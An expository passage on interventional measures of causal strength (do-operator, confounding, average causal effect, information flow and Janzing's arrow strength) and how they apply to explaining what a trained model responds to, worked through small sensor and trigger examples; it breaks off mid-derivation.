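# Measuring causal strength by intervention to explain what a learned model responds to

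## Interventions, confounding and what it means for a model to respond to a feature

Measures of causal strength quantify how strongly one variable influences another. Researchers now apply them to trained machine-learning models to find out what a model responds to, meaning which parts of its input, or which of its internal components, make a difference to its output. A record of inputs and outputs only partly answers this question, because inputs tend to vary together, and one of them can predict the output very well without playing any part in producing it. To test whether an input affects the output, researchers have to change that input deliberately and see whether the output changes.

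Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics for reasoning about interventions, and the same few definitions apply to both drug trials and neural networks.

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The geneticist Sewall Wright combined such graphs with equations in the 1920s, and Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains why the equations alone were not enough. For example, the severity of a symptom might be written as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, β is a constant and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which reads as though the symptom causes the disease. An arrow from disease to symptom rules out that reading.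 Most of the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct effect, whereas including one assumes only that there may be an effect, whose size still has to be measured.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as a set of background variables determined outside the model, a set of variables determined inside it, a function, or structural equation, for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and from background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables. The theory also assumes that each function is a separate mechanism, so changing one does not change the others.

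The do-operator depends on that assumption. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The interventional distribution, P(Y | do(X = x)), is the distribution of Y in this altered model. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) comes from the unaltered model and describes Y among the cases where X happened to equal x.

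Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of dice to show the difference between conditioning and intervening. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y their difference. A sum of 2 means two ones, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is still zero one time in six, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

The dice act here as confounders, common causes that make two variables move together even though neither influences the other. Confounders can also distort an influence that does exist. *From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016) gives an example in which Z follows a bell curve centered on zero, X = 5Z and Y = X + 5Z. Y averages 2 among cases where X happens to equal 1, but only 1 when an intervention sets X to 1, because half of the apparent effect came from Z.

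Confounding can reverse the sign of an apparent effect. In a medical example that Bareinboim and colleagues constructed, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40% if no one were. The confounder is a natural resistance to the disease. Resistant patients tend to survive, and only they develop a symptom for which doctors prescribe the drug, so the treated group contains far more of them.

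No statistical test on observational data alone can detect this kind of bias. Pearl argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that is untestable with such data, and Lopez-Paz adds that a hidden confounder whose effects can take any form can reproduce any pattern of dependence.

### A model with two features

A small example makes the same point about a model. Z is a fair coin. Two features, X and W, each copy Z correctly with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. The model outputs Y = W. Z could represent whether it rained overnight, X and W the readings of two rain sensors, and the model a program that reads only W. The causal graph has arrows from Z to X, from Z to W and from W to Y, but none from X to Y.

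Suppose an observer sees X = 1. Since Z is a fair coin, the probability that Z = 1 is now 0.9. If Z is 1, W is 1 with probability 0.9; if Z is 0, W is 1 with probability 0.1. So

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Now suppose someone sets X to 1. The equation for X has gone, and its value no longer carries any news about Z, which remains a fair coin. The equation for W still holds. So

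P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Setting X to 0 also gives 0.5. X predicts the output without influencing it. For W, observing a value and setting W to that value give the same result, because Z can affect the output only through W.

| Feature | Chance that Y = 1 when the feature happens to be 1 | … happens to be 0 | Chance that Y = 1 when someone sets the feature to 1 | … sets it to 0 |
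|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This suggests that a model responds to a feature if setting the feature to different values can change the model's output distribution. *Null importance* (2026) measures a feature's causal relevance by the largest divergence between the output distributions for any two settings of the feature. A feature is causally null if every setting gives the same distribution. X is null by this test, and W is not.

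However, this definition can count a feature as null even when the model uses it. If the model in the example instead outputs 1 exactly when X and W differ, flipping X flips the output on every input. But W is 1 half the time regardless of X, so the output is also 1 half the time under either setting of X, and X still counts as null. Comparing distributions measures the model's behaviour across many inputs, where changes to individual outputs can cancel, so a null result does not prove that the model makes no use of the feature.

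### Relative entropy and mutual information

Some measures of causal strength compare whole distributions, and they need a yardstick for how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Relative entropy is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if P allows an outcome that Q excludes. It also depends on the order of the two. From the distribution (0.82, 0.18) to a fair coin it is 0.32 bits; the other way round it is 0.38.

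Mutual information is the relative entropy from the actual joint distribution of two variables to the one they would have if they were independent but kept their separate frequencies. It is the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about the other. In the example, the mutual information is 1 bit between W and Y, since each determines the other, and 0.32 bits between X and Y.

Those 0.32 bits measure an association. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish cause from effect, nor can it distinguish an influence from a common cause. If someone set X by tossing a separate coin, the mutual information between X and Y would fall to zero.

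### A neural network as a causal model

A neural network is a chain of layers of many simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) state as a proposition that every feedforward network (one without loops) therefore has a corresponding structural causal model. The units are the model's variables, and their computations are its equations. The background variables influence the inputs and can act as hidden common causes, as when the same lighting affects neighbouring pixels.

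In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network in this form. The input X determines a first layer of activations, H₁ = f₁(X), these determine a second, H₂ = f₂(H₁), and the second layer determines the output, Y = f₃(H₂). Once the input and the intervention are fixed, so are all the activations and the output. Applying the do-operator then means changing a value while the network runs. An experimenter can set a unit to zero, which is one form of ablation, or replace its activation with the value it had on a different input, which researchers call patching.

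Scientists who study nature rarely know the mechanisms behind their data and have to guess at them, though Bareinboim and colleagues find exceptions in parts of physics and molecular biology. When the mechanisms are known, any causal quantity can be calculated directly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that all the low-level causal facts about a deep network are available, and that researchers can measure and manipulate its parts with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. Researchers still lack an account that a person can follow, because a list of a billion multiplications can explain the output completely without helping a reader understand it.

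We can also experiment on a single case with a network, by running it twice on the same input, once with an intervention and once without. In the drug example, no trial could measure the probability that patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug, because nobody can bring those patients back and treat them. Bareinboim and colleagues calculated it to be about 2%, but only because they had written the equations themselves.

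The extent of this advantage is debatable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about what a language model would have output on the same prompt, under an intervention that nobody observed, remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for a single activation, because the experimenter can overwrite it and rerun the prompt, keeping any random numbers used to choose words the same. The objection is stronger for interventions on a concept such as honesty, because it may be unclear which activations to overwrite.

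A network's equations also do not include the process that generates its inputs. The weights of the rain program determine that Y = W, but they contain no information about rain or about why the two sensors usually agree.

### Three different questions about influence

It follows that "does this feature matter?" can mean several things, and the answers can differ for one and the same model.

One meaning concerns how a program's output depends on its inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a feature in the world from the value entered into the program. Changing the entered value does not change the feature in the world. To find the average effect, one fixes the chosen inputs and draws the others from their usual joint distribution, regardless of the fixed values. This requires only the causal knowledge that a program's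 inputs cause its output. This calculation gave 0.5 for X in the rain example.

A doctor or a regulator may instead want to know whether the feature influences the real outcome that the model predicts. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream and drownings. Raising the ice cream sales figure in a model's input raises the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream does not cause drowning. Likewise, changing the sensor reading W from 0 to 1 always changes the rain program's output, so W has the largest possible effect on the model, but pouring water on the sensor does not cause rain.

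The remaining question is whether an internal part of the model affects its output. Joshi and colleagues discuss a language model that refuses some requests. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, may predict refusals accurately. This would show that the activations carry information about refusal, but not that changing them would change the model's behaviour, since something computed in an earlier layer could drive both. Suppose the rain program stores X in one memory cell and W in another, and computes its output from W. The cell holding X matches the output 82% of the time, but overwriting it doesn't change the output.

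### Estimands and identifiability

Because these questions have different answers, a study has to state which quantity it is trying to estimate, called the estimand. Joshi and colleagues define the estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if it could be computed exactly. They distinguish it from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. In the rain program, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is one estimand, equal to 0.82, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is another, equal to 0.5. A very large sample brings an estimate of the first closer to 0.82, but doesn't make it a better estimate of the second.

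An estimand is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions together determine its value uniquely. In Pearl's formal definition, any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data must agree on the estimand. Finding two such models that disagree is enough to show that the estimand is not identifiable.

The example supplies such a pair. An analyst who sees only X and Y, and knows nothing about how the program works, would find that both are 1 in 41% of cases, both are 0 in another 41%, and they differ in the remaining 18%. The true model produces these figures, but so does a rival in which X is a fair coin and Y copies it directly with probability 0.82. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5 under the true model and 0.82 under the rival. More records of X and Y would never distinguish the two models, but an experiment on X would, as would suitable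 further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined.

Access to a network's equations removes this obstacle for interventions on its own inputs and activations, provided one also knows, or can sample from, the inputs it will receive. One must still choose what to estimate. Asiaee defines the estimand as an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and points out that changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, if a program outputs 1 only when both sensors, X and W, read 1, then setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the average output by the probability that W is 1, which is 0.5 over all nights and 0.9 over rainy nights.

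## Measuring strength by setting a variable

The simplest way to measure influence is to set a variable to one value, then to another, and compare the average output. The difference is the average causal effect. For X set to x instead of x*, it is

ACE = E[Y | do(X = x)] − E[Y | do(X = x*)],

where E stands for the mean. The rain program outputs the reading of sensor W and ignores sensor X. Changing W from 0 to 1 therefore has an average causal effect of 1, and changing X has an effect of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculate a version of this quantity for each input of a neural network.

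The average causal effect has a sign and is measured in the units of the outcome. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019) give the example of a lottery in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. If X is whether a person has won and Y is that person's monthly spending, the effect is a dollar amount, probably a large one. It doesn't depend on how many people win.

The average causal effect depends on which two values one compares. If an output rises and then falls as a feature increases, the effect of moving from the lowest value to the highest may be zero. The average effect can also be zero when the feature changes individual outputs a lot. Suppose a weather model always predicts 20 degrees when a feature is off, and predicts 10 or 30 degrees equally often when it is on. The mean is 20 either way, so the average causal effect is zero.

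### Comparing whole distributions

A distance between the two output distributions would detect the change in the weather model. One such distance is the total variation,

TV = ½ Σ |P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x*))|,

where the sum runs over the outputs y. It is the largest difference that the change of setting makes to the probability of any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For the weather model it is 1, because the two settings never produce the same prediction. For a yes-or-no output it equals the size of the average causal effect.

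Relative entropy is another option, but it works poorly when a variable fully determines the output. In the rain program, the output is never 1 when W is set to 0, so the relative entropy from do(W = 1) to do(W = 0) is infinite. If the program flipped its output once in a thousand runs, the relative entropy would drop to 9.9 bits, while the total variation would fall only from 1 to 0.998.

Both distances ignore how far apart the outputs are, so predictions of 20 and 20.1 degrees count as no closer than predictions of 20 and 30. They also have no sign, so they don't show whether the output rises or falls. As Schamberg and colleagues say, someone deciding whether to quit smoking has more use for knowing how much quitting would lower their cancer risk than for knowing how many bits of information smoking and cancer share.

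### What to compare a setting with

An experimenter who sets X to x can compare the resulting outputs with those under another setting of X, those without any intervention, or those in cases where X happened to equal x. All three comparisons appear in the literature as measures of causal influence, and their results can differ greatly.

Schamberg and colleagues define a version of the comparison with no interference, which they call the specific total effect:

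D( P(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σ p(x′) P(Y | do(x′)) ).

The sum runs over all values x′ of X and gives the output distribution when someone sets X at random, using each value as often as it usually occurs. In the rain program, this makes the two outputs equally likely, so each setting of W has a specific effect of 1 bit and each setting of X has none. The effect is no longer infinite because the mixture includes every output that any setting in it can produce.

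Averaging the specific effects over the usual frequencies of X gives information flow, a measure that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed in 2008:

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ].

The outer sum runs over x, the next over y, and the one in the denominator over x′. The formula gives the mutual information between X and Y in an experiment where someone sets X at random. Replacing every do(x) with an observed x gives ordinary mutual information. Unlike ordinary mutual information, the flow has a direction. The flow from W to the output is 1 bit, but the flow from the output to W is zero, since overwriting the output doesn't change the sensor.

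Setting X at random can give a different output distribution from leaving it alone. For example, take the program that outputs 1 only when both sensors read 1. When nobody interferes, the sensors usually agree and the output is 1 in 41% of cases. When a separate coin toss sets X, the sensors agree only half the time and the output is 1 in 25% of cases. Setting X to 1 raises this to 50%. The resulting output distribution is 0.21 bits from the randomised one but only 0.02 bits from the undisturbed one.

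Averaged over both settings of X, the distance from the randomised distribution is 0.31 bits, which is the information flow, and the distance from the undisturbed distribution is 0.39 bits. The extra 0.08 bits come from breaking the connection between X and W, and don't indicate whether different settings of X have different effects. A comparison with the undisturbed P(Y) is still useful to someone who plans to fix X and wants to know how much the system's output will change, but it is a misleading measure of how much the value of X matters.

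*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) makes a related objection to information flow itself. An intervention perturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the unperturbed system. In the two-sensor program, the 0.31 bits apply to a system whose sensors no longer agree. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, but some researchers prefer to disturb the system less. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) assigns strength to single arrows instead of to variables. This also handles the program that outputs 1 when X and W differ, for which the information flow from X is zero.

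Ay and Polani also defined a version that holds other variables fixed. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains, it measures the mutual information between X and Y when the background variables are set to chosen values and X is randomised. In the two-sensor program, the flow is 1 bit when W is held at 1, because X then determines the output, and 0 bits when W is held at 0, because X then has no effect. The average over the two settings of W is 0.5 bits, more than the 0.31 bits when W varies freely.

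Mutual information is also the drop in Y's entropy, or uncertainty, when we learn X. Replacing learning X with setting X gives another causal measure, causal information gain, which *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies. In the two-sensor program, the output's entropy is 0.98 bits when the program is undisturbed and averages 0.5 bits after X is set. The gain is therefore 0.48 bits, while the flow is 0.31 bits.

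A change in entropy can miss a large effect of a single setting, because entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, not which outcome is likely. Schamberg and colleagues give an example in which a cause present one time in seven raises the probability of an event from 0.1 to 0.8, so the event's overall probability is 0.2. An event with probability 0.8 is as uncertain as one with probability 0.2, so introducing the cause leaves the entropy unchanged, even though it moves the distribution by 1.2 bits.

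### Observing a value against setting it

Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, uses the remaining comparison, between setting X to x and observing that it equals x. The paper introduces the divergence

D( P(Y | X = x) ‖ P(Y | do(X = x)) )

as a measure of the average "strength" of the intervention's effect, and then averages it over the observed frequencies of x.

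The rain program shows that this divergence does not measure strength. X has no effect on the output, but the divergence is 0.32 bits for either value of X, because observing X gives information about the output and setting it does not. For W, observing and setting give identical results, so the divergence is zero.

| Comparison | X (ignored by the program) | W (determines the output) |
|---|---|---|
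| Setting 1 against setting 0, difference in means | 0 | 1 |
| Each setting against random settings, average (information flow) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Observing a value against setting it, average | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |

The last row ranks the sensors in the wrong order, for a reason that follows from Raginsky's own results. If no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, setting X doesn't change Y's distribution, so P(Y | do(x)) equals P(Y). The averaged divergence is then measured from P(Y | x) to P(Y), which makes it the ordinary mutual information. A variable with no effect therefore gets a score equal to its full mutual information with the output, here 0.32 bits. Raginsky reads a small value as a sign that one can learn the causal effect from observation alone.

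For sequences of inputs and outputs there is an exact statement of what the gap contains. It uses directed information, which the information theorist James Massey defined in 1990 as

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹),

where Xⁱ means the inputs up to step i and the sum runs over the n steps. Each term is the information that the inputs so far give about the current output beyond what the earlier outputs already give. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, consider a process in which inputs and outputs alternate and each depends only on what came before in the sequence. They show that the average divergence between observing the inputs and setting them equals I(Yⁿ⁻¹ → Xⁿ), the information flowing back from earlier outputs to later inputs. Mutual information splits into the two directions:

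I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹ → Xⁿ).

Suppose a program ignores its inputs and tosses a fair coin at each of two steps, and its user copies the first output into the second input. The inputs and outputs share 1 bit of mutual information. The forward term is zero and the feedback term is 1 bit, so the association comes entirely from the user's response to the program.

The name "directed information" can mislead when the association comes from a common cause. Under Raginsky's extension of the definition to arbitrary sets of variables, two effects of a common cause have positive directed information in both directions, although neither influences the other. In the rain program, the directed information from the output to X is 0.32 bits, but the output does not affect the sensor.

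The gap is more useful as a test for confounding. Raginsky shows that if the gap disappears after conditioning on suitable variables that X does not affect, then adjusting for those variables recovers the interventional distribution from observational data. In the rain example, an analyst who could observe whether it had rained (Z) would find no gap among rainy nights or among dry ones. Averaging the two groups' output rates with equal weights would give the correct interventional probability of 0.5.

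### Which values, and how often

Unlike the average causal effect, information flow depends on how often each value of X occurs. The difference is greatest for rare causes. Suppose that a model outputs 1 exactly when its input contains a certain trigger, that 1 input in 1,000 contains it, and that nothing else affects the output.

Inserting the trigger changes the output from 0 to 1, so the average causal effect is 1, the largest possible. There is no confounding, so the information flow at the observed frequencies equals the mutual information:

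0.001 × log₂ 1,000 + 0.999 × log₂ (1/0.999) = 0.0100 + 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits.

The two terms are the specific effects of the trigger's presence (9.97 bits) and absence (0.0014 bits), each weighted by how often that state occurs. The average is small only because the trigger is rare. Schamberg and colleagues make the same point with the lottery. Winning has a large effect on spending, but almost nobody wins, so the entropy of the cause is low. Mutual information can't exceed that entropy, so by this measure the lottery has a negligible effect on spending.

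Expressing the flow as a share can hide how small it is. The trigger accounts for all of the entropy in the trigger model's output, but that entropy is only 0.011 bits. Schamberg and colleagues propose a different ratio for single settings, dividing the specific effect by the sum of that effect and the entropy that remains in Y after the intervention. This ratio is 1 whether the trigger is set to present or absent, because both settings leave the output certain, so it doesn't show that removing a trigger that is rarely present changes almost nothing.

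Instead of following observed frequencies, an experimenter can set each value equally often. The flow from the trigger is then 1 bit, but this figure depends on how one describes the input. If the input is described as one slot that can hold any of 1,000 words, one of which is the trigger, setting each word equally often inserts the trigger once in 1,000 runs. The flow is then back to 0.011 bits, though the model has not changed.

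A third choice is to use whatever frequencies make the information flow largest. Raginsky points out that interventions on X define what engineers call a channel, with the chosen value as its input and Y as its output. The largest mutual information that a channel allows is its capacity:

C = max I(X → Y), taken over all frequencies with which one might set X.

The trigger's capacity is 1 bit whether we describe it as a two-valued feature or as one word among 1,000, because an experimenter can insert it half the time. Equal frequencies don't always maximize the flow, even for two values. In the two-sensor program, setting X to 1 in half of the runs gives a flow of 0.311 bits, while setting it to 1 in 40% of runs gives the capacity, 0.322 bits.

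Capacity describes what someone with free control of X could do to the output. This is useful to someone worried that an attacker might insert the trigger, but capacity can be very high even if the value that changes the output never occurs in normal use. The observed frequencies are more relevant for explaining the model's everyday outputs, but sampling at those frequencies makes experiments less efficient. More than a third of random samples of 1,000 inputs would contain no trigger, so an experimenter relying on one could easily conclude that the output never changes.

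Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute about genes. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) propose measuring how finely a cause controls its effect by the mutual information between the effect and interventions on the cause. They show that this quantity is well defined only with a probability distribution over the cause's states.

Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, discusses one of their examples, a fruit fly gene. Cells can cut and rejoin the gene's RNA copy in 38,016 ways, each leading to a different protein. If all the ways are equally likely, this splicing process has a specificity of 15.2 bits. The DNA has a specificity of 0 bits, even though changing it could make a large difference, because all the nerve cells in the comparison carry the same version of the gene.

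Weber objects to using observed frequencies because the result then depends heavily on the population, and notes that the 15.2-bit figure depends on equal frequencies, which real cells are unlikely to show. Counting every physically possible state equally is no better, because it includes bizarre cases such as enzymes that change what they recognise after each cut. Weber would count only states that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. For a language model, this might mean testing only inputs that someone could plausibly write, though researchers would still have to decide which inputs qualify.

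Mutual information may also measure only part of what "specific" means. Bourrat argues in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that the term covers at least two concepts and that most information-theoretic measures have captured just one. For example, a dial might have four equally frequent positions, two that output 0 and two that output 1. Its flow is 1 bit, the same as a simple switch's, although only the switch has a different output for each position.

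Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, reject observed frequencies for much the same reason as Weber. With observed frequencies, a light switch's power over a bulb would depend on how often people in the house used it. But if a plant dies because a friend failed to water it, equal frequencies make the Queen of England's failure to water it count just as much.

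Comolatti and Hoel prefer to sample states close to the actual one. For a system in state 001, they might allow changes to at most one digit, giving 001, 000, 011 and 101 a probability of 1/4 each. This keeps the comparison realistic and takes little computation, but it can miss effects that need several changes at once. If a model responds only to three particular words together, changing one word at a time in an ordinary sentence will not reveal that response.

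### How far the measures agree

Comolatti and Hoel compared over a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They found that nearly all combine the sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e, which is P(e | c), with its necessity, which is 1 − P(e | not c). Some measures use generalisations of these, which describe how reliably causes lead to particular effects and how far different causes lead to the same effect. The probabilities are those that result from interventions.

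Comolatti and Hoel tested the measures on a simulated system with eight states, varying how reliably each state led to its main successor and how many states shared a successor. Most of the measures rose as the transitions became more reliable and fell as more states shared a successor. The pattern was similar for observed, equal and local frequencies. The main exception was a measure based on flipping single digits, which depends on how one labels the states. They conclude that researchers need not settle on one measure.

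That conclusion holds for broad trends, but not for the size of an effect or for rankings. Several of their measures, applied to the rare trigger, differ by a factor of about a thousand:

| Measure | Formula | Value for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (Eells) | P(e \| c) − P(e \| not c) | 1 |
| Difference from the overall rate (Suppes) | P(e \| c) − P(e) | 0.999 |
| Causal power (Cheng) | [P(e \| c) − P(e \| not c)] / [1 − P(e \| not c)] | 1 |
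| Covariation ("Galton") | P(c) P(not c) [P(e \| c) − P(e \| not c)] | 0.001 |
| Information flow, observed frequencies | as above | 0.011 bits |
| Effective information | information flow with equal frequencies | 1 bit |

Information flow and average causal effect can also rank features in opposite orders. Suppose that a feature of another model is present in half of all inputs and raises the probability of an output from 0.5 to 0.65. Its average causal effect is only 0.15, but its information flow at observed frequencies is 0.017 bits, more than the trigger's 0.011.

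In *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2017), the philosopher Jan Sprenger tries to choose between measures by stating conditions that a good one should satisfy. He starts from the idea that strength should depend on the probability of the effect under the cause and under some alternative, rising with the first probability and not with the second. He then proves which measures satisfy various further conditions.

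One of these conditions applies when an effect combines several outcomes, as passing an exam includes passing with honours and passing without. Adding an outcome to the effect should increase the strength if the cause makes that outcome more likely, and reduce it if the cause makes that outcome less likely. Only differences in probability satisfy this condition. They also add up, so the effect on passing is the effect on passing with honours plus the effect on passing without.

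Another condition is that strengths should multiply along a chain. If W copies Z correctly 90% of the time and Y copies W correctly 90% of the time, each link has a strength of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The whole chain has a strength of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8. Sprenger proves that, when the alternative to a cause is its absence, only the difference measure and measures that always rank causes in the same order as it does satisfy this condition. Information flow does not satisfy it. If Z is a fair coin, each link carries 0.53 bits, but the chain carries 0.32 bits rather than 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.28.

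Sprenger also argues against ratios such as P(e | c) / P(e | not c). Rain in New York increases umbrella sales there but has no effect on whether FC Barcelona wins its next Champions League match. The ratio for "umbrella sales rise and Barcelona wins" is the same as for umbrella sales alone, because Barcelona's chance of winning cancels out. If rain raises the probability of higher sales from 0.2 to 0.8 and Barcelona wins half its matches, the ratio is 4 for both effects, but the difference between the probabilities with and without rain is 0.6 for sales alone and 0.3 for the combined effect. A doctor relying on ratios might think that a painkiller strongly affects headaches and cholesterol together, when it affects only headaches.

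These arguments are only as strong as the conditions they assume. Sprenger defends multiplication partly as the simplest rule that fits, so someone who cares more about information than simplicity could reject it. The conditions also apply to one cause and one effect at a time, while information flow covers every value of a variable at once. Sprenger recommends the difference as a default but accepts that other measures may suit other purposes.

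Sprenger also favors the difference because it does not depend on how often the cause occurs. Subtracting the overall rate of an effect, as Suppes does, would make a drug's measured strength depend on the design of the trial. The measure could never exceed 1/3 in a trial with 100 treated and 50 untreated patients, but it could reach 2/3 if those numbers were reversed. The same objection applies to information flow, which also changes with the share of patients treated.

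But when a cause has more than two values, "not c" covers several alternatives, such as a placebo and an older drug, and the difference then depends on how often each occurs. Sprenger accepts this because the frequencies express what one is comparing the cause with. So the difference avoids the choice of frequencies only when the variable has two values or the researcher names both settings.

Backup causes are a harder case for any measure based on differences. Sprenger describes an assassin who poisons a king's wine while a second assassin waits to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks the wine and dies. The poisoning barely changed the probability of death, so the difference is close to zero, although the poison was enough to kill him. Sprenger replies that being sufficient for an effect is different from making a difference to it. A program that outputs 1 when either of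 two sensors, X or W, reads 1 has the same structure. Whenever W is 1, changing X from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output, even though X = 1 alone would be enough to make the output 1.

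## Measuring strength by cutting the link between two variables

Setting a variable cuts it off from its own causes and changes everything that depends on it. A more limited experiment leaves the variable alone and interferes with one arrow leading out of it. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Dominik Janzing, David Balduzzi, Moritz Grosse-Wentrup and Bernhard Schölkopf picture an arrow as a wire carrying the cause's value to a device that computes the effect. They cut the wire, feed random values into the loose end, and measure how much the joint distribution of all the variables changes.

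A causal graph and its probabilities already determine the result of every intervention, so the strength of an arrow adds no new facts. Strength is useful for simplifying, because anyone who draws a causal graph needs a criterion for which influences are weak enough to leave out.

### Conditions for a measure of one arrow

The four researchers begin with conditions that the strength of an arrow from X to Y should satisfy. One condition uses conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), the average number of bits of information X gives about Y to someone who already knows Z. Here Z stands for all the other direct causes of Y, not for the coin in the rain example.

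1. If an arrow has zero strength, deleting it leaves a graph that still fits the data. In other words, X gives no information about Y once Z is known.
2. If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength is the mutual information between X and Y.
3. The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of their values occurs. This condition is called locality.
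4. The strength is at least I(X; Y | Z).
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength together, every smaller set of those arrows also has zero strength.

The argument for locality is that the strength of the arrow from X to Y should not depend on how the value of X arose. The lower bound in condition 4 is justified because, once Z is known, only the arrow can make Y depend on X. Condition 4 also implies condition 1.

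For condition 2, *Quantifying causal influences* uses mutual information rather than channel capacity, because capacity gives weight to rare values of X, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data.

### Why familiar measures fail

Most familiar measures fail on the exclusive-or, Y = X xor Z, which outputs 1 exactly when X and Z differ. Let X and Z be independent fair coins. The average causal effect of X and the information flow from it are both zero, since the changes to individual outputs cancel. Knowing X doesn't reduce the variance of Y either. Any of these measures would give the arrow from X to Y zero strength and so allow us to delete it. The remaining graph would wrongly imply that X is irrelevant to Y once Z is known, although X determines Y completely in that case.

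Information flow gives the right answer of 1 bit here if one holds Z fixed while randomising X, but this version violates locality. Suppose Z causes X, and X copies Z correctly 90% of the time. Once Z is set, only the copying error is uncertain, so the flow from X to Y is 0.47 bits. If X causes Z instead, with the same error rate, setting Z has no effect on X, and the flow is 1 bit. The flow differs even though X and Z have the same joint distribution in both cases and Y follows the same rule.

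Conditional mutual information has a subtler fault. In the rain program, sensor W is the only direct cause of the output, so conditions 2 and 3 give the arrow from W a strength of 1 bit. Suppose a programmer changes the code so that, once in a million runs, it outputs sensor X's reading instead. X is now a direct cause too, so the conditional measure has to take X as known. Since X already makes W partly predictable, the measure falls from 1 bit to 0.68, even though the change almost never affects the output.

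### The cut

With X and Z as the causes of Y, cutting the arrow from X to Y produces the distribution

P_cut(x, y, z) = P(x, z) Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′),

where the sum runs over the values x′ of X. The real X keeps its usual relation to Z, but Y now receives x′, an independent draw from X's own distribution. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy from the original distribution to the new one:

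C(X → Y) = D(P ‖ P_cut).

X's own distribution is the natural choice for the values fed into the cut arrow because an experimenter can observe it at the cut. Drawing values that match the current Z would require another connection, from Z. For the same reason, an experimenter who cuts several arrows feeds each one its own independent values.

In the exclusive-or, four combinations of X, Z and Y are equally likely before the cut and eight are equally likely after it, so the strength is log₂(8/4) = 1 bit. In the rain program, cutting the arrow from W makes the two outputs equally likely whatever the sensors read, which also gives 1 bit. An arrow from X to the output would have zero strength, because the program does not use that input.

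The cut changes only the rule for Y, so one can calculate the strength from Y and its direct causes alone:

C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, z) D( P(Y | x, z) ‖ P_cut(Y | z) ).

The two-sensor program outputs 1 only when both sensors read 1. The arrow from X has a strength of 0.5 bits, which equals the average information flow from X with W held fixed.

One can also report a strength for each situation instead of averaging. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this for the influence of an agent's actions, and proves that its measure is a pointwise version of arrow strength when the agent chooses actions without regard to the situation. In the two-sensor program, such a measure would be 1 bit when W is 1 and zero otherwise, which is more informative than the average of 0.5 bits.

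### Splitting the strength in two

The formula for arrow strength contains the logarithm of P(y | x, z) / P_cut(y | z). Multiplying and dividing by P(y | z) splits it into a sum:

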